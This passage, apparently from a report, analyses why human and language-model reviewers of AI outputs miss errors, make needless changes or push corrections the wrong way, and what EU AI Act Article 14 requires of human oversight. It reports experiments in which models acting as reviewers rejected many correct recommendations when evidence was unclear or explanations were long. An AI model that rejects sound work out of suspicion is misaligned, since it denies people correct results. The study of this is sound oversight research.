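A more specific instruction helped. In two smaller tests, Hwang and colleagues told models to check whether the flaw affected all the designs equally, and not to drop a recommendation just because a flaw existed. The models kept 119 of 120 right recommendations, up from 108 with the ordinary review, and replaced 75 of 120 wrong ones with the best design, up from 71. If the models had only become more reluctant to change recommendations, they would have replaced fewer wrong ones. The improvement on both measures suggests that they got better at working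 out what the flaw meant.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A low d′ points to a lack of knowledge or evidence, and a badly placed threshold points to incentives or beliefs. But several causes can produce the same numbers. Someone who trusts the AI too much and someone who finds corrections tedious will both have a high threshold. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change one possible cause at a time, preferably for a random half of the reviewers, and see which failures become rarer:

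| Failure | Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercorrection | Lack of knowledge | Ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the AI's | The reviewer's own answer is wrong |
| Undercorrection | Too much trust in the AI | Ask for the reviewer's own answer first | The reviewer's own answer is right, but the reviewer switches to the AI's wrong one |
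| Undercorrection | Corrections take too much work | Let reviewers report an error with one click | They report more real errors |
| Overcorrection | Too much suspicion | Penalise needless changes | Reviewers make fewer needless changes but also catch fewer errors |
| Overcorrection | Poor diagnosis | Provide clearer evidence | Reviewers make fewer needless changes and catch as many errors |
| Overcorrection | A wish to be seen working | Hide from managers who changed what | Reviewers make fewer needless changes |
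| Wrong direction | Missing information | Provide the information | More changes go the right way |
| Wrong direction | A motive other than accuracy | Ask for a private estimate as well | The private estimate goes the right way and the official change doesn't |

### Why reviewers leave errors in place

Half of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but as the AI got worse, their final answers became less accurate than their first ones. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so anyone who switched to its answer replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain those switches. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians came to doubt themselves more than the AI, because their confidence in their own answers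 fell faster than their trust in it.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may also change how they behave. In the last block, physicians who answered first got 52 percent of their final answers right, while those who saw the AI's answer at the start got 65 percent right. The researchers had expected the group that answered first to do better.

Trust in the AI doesn't explain every error that reviewers miss. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Over-reliance on the AI accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with its help.

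Another way to test for trust is to change the label on an output, as Goulas and colleagues did with teachers. A third is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. A test that uses a warning should also include correct outputs, to show whether the warning only lowered people's threshold for rejecting any output.

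An evaluator can test whether effort is the problem by varying how much work a correction takes, as Beck and colleagues did. Letting reviewers report an error with one click is a better test than shortening the form, because reviewers who must supply the right value may stay silent when they don't know it. If reviewers also flag many more correct outputs, the easier procedure has lowered their threshold for flagging without making them better at finding errors.

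### Why reviewers change too much

Chen and colleagues separated two causes of needless rejection by changing the evidence. In one condition, the models saw review excerpts without the names of the restaurants they described. In the other, each excerpt carried a name. These are the shares of right recommendations that three models rejected, first with no account of the AI's checks and then with the most elaborate one:

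| Model | Excerpts without names | Excerpts with names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

When the excerpts didn't name the restaurants, about 60 percent of the reasons the models gave for rejecting a correct recommendation were that they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. That reason disappeared when the names were included, and the models still caught nearly all the errors, so much of the overcorrection had come from poor evidence.

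The rest looks more like suspicion. Even with names, the three models rejected more correct recommendations when the account was longer. About half of the remaining reasons were that no excerpt confirmed a requirement, so the models were treating unproven recommendations as wrong. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the drop in rejections doesn't depend on them.

The substitution test that Agarwal and colleagues ran on an image critic can measure the benefit of better diagnoses when poor diagnosis is the problem, but it is no use when a reviewer makes changes for show.

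Research on forecasting suggests that some people make corrections for reasons other than accuracy. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews studies in which managers adjusted forecasts to show that they had checked them, to appear competent, to stay in practice, or to please colleagues who liked smooth-looking forecasts. Appearing competent is a stronger motive where nobody measures accuracy after the adjustment.

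Hiding reviewers' names from managers would be a good way to test why reviewers make needless changes, because those who are suspicious of the output should keep making them and those who want credit should make fewer. An organisation could also add a "checked, no change needed" button so that reviewers can show they did the work without altering anything.

Forecasters can also overcorrect because they don't know what the forecast already includes. If the software has already allowed for a promotion, a planner who adds the expected sales counts them twice. In Feddersen's own experiment, people made smaller harmful changes, and more consistent ones, when the software showed how trend, season and events contributed to each forecast. But the changes were worst when people could adjust those parts separately.

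### Why changes go the wrong way

A single wrong-direction change to a forecast may be bad luck, but a pattern over many cases calls for another explanation.

Corrections can fail because of poor information. Feddersen describes an experiment in which participants kept acting on rumours that gave the right direction only 62.5 percent of the time. Another study in the same review compared forecasters who knew both the industry and the particular product with those who knew only the industry. Only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate, so an evaluator who wants to test for missing information should supply details about the case at hand.

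A forecaster may also knowingly choose the wrong direction. Feddersen lists several such practices from studies of organisations, including "sandbagging" and "hedging". For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has a reason to lower it, and a factory manager who fears running out of stock has a reason to raise it.

A private estimate can reveal whether a forecaster distorted a wrong forecast or lacked information, if the forecaster has no reason to distort the private estimate too. For example, the evaluator could be the only one to see it and could offer a small reward for accuracy. If the private estimate is also wrong, missing information is the more likely cause. Without private estimates, an evaluator can check whether the errors serve people's interests, such as forecasts that are too low only in departments that pay bonuses for beating them.

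A manager may have a good reason to raise a forecast, such as the danger of running out of a medicine. Raising it makes the forecast less accurate but may improve the decision. The remedy is to record expected demand and desired stock separately, and more training in forecasting would not help.

### What a legal duty of oversight guarantees

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes the duty as ensuring that a human is able to override, not just that one is present.

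A reviewer's power to override an AI's outputs doesn't show whether their oversight helps. Reviewers A and B both have that power, and so does a third who never uses it. With 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, A improves the results, B makes them worse and the third changes nothing.

The law can arguably be read more strictly. Under the article, people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires the overseer to have power over the system, access to relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. A provider can build the first two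 into a product, but self-control and intentions depend largely on the reviewer and the employer.

The EU's data protection supervisor goes further, defining effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). B would fail that test at 100 errors per 1,000 outputs and pass it at 500. The article itself contains no such test. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* warns that oversight can create a false sense of security if people systematically fail at it.

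Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. If the two judge independently, a pair of reviewers like A would stop 84 percent of wrong matches, compared with 60 percent for one reviewer, but would also stop 4 percent of right ones. A pair like B would stop 99 percent of wrong matches and 28 percent of right ones. Two people who both trust the system too much will tend to miss the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

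None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to the uses the Act lists from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Commission's updated text shows no change to Article 14.

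The technical standards matter a great deal because a system that meets the official ones will count as complying with the law. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that methods of checking compliance will range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. Only an experiment can show whether staff use an override button well, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists and that they have had training.

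Regulators who ask for experiments will have to decide what counts as success. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible criteria: people working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than people working without it. In the first block of their experiment, the physicians failed the first criterion. In the other three blocks, they met it because the AI had become so bad, but they failed the second.
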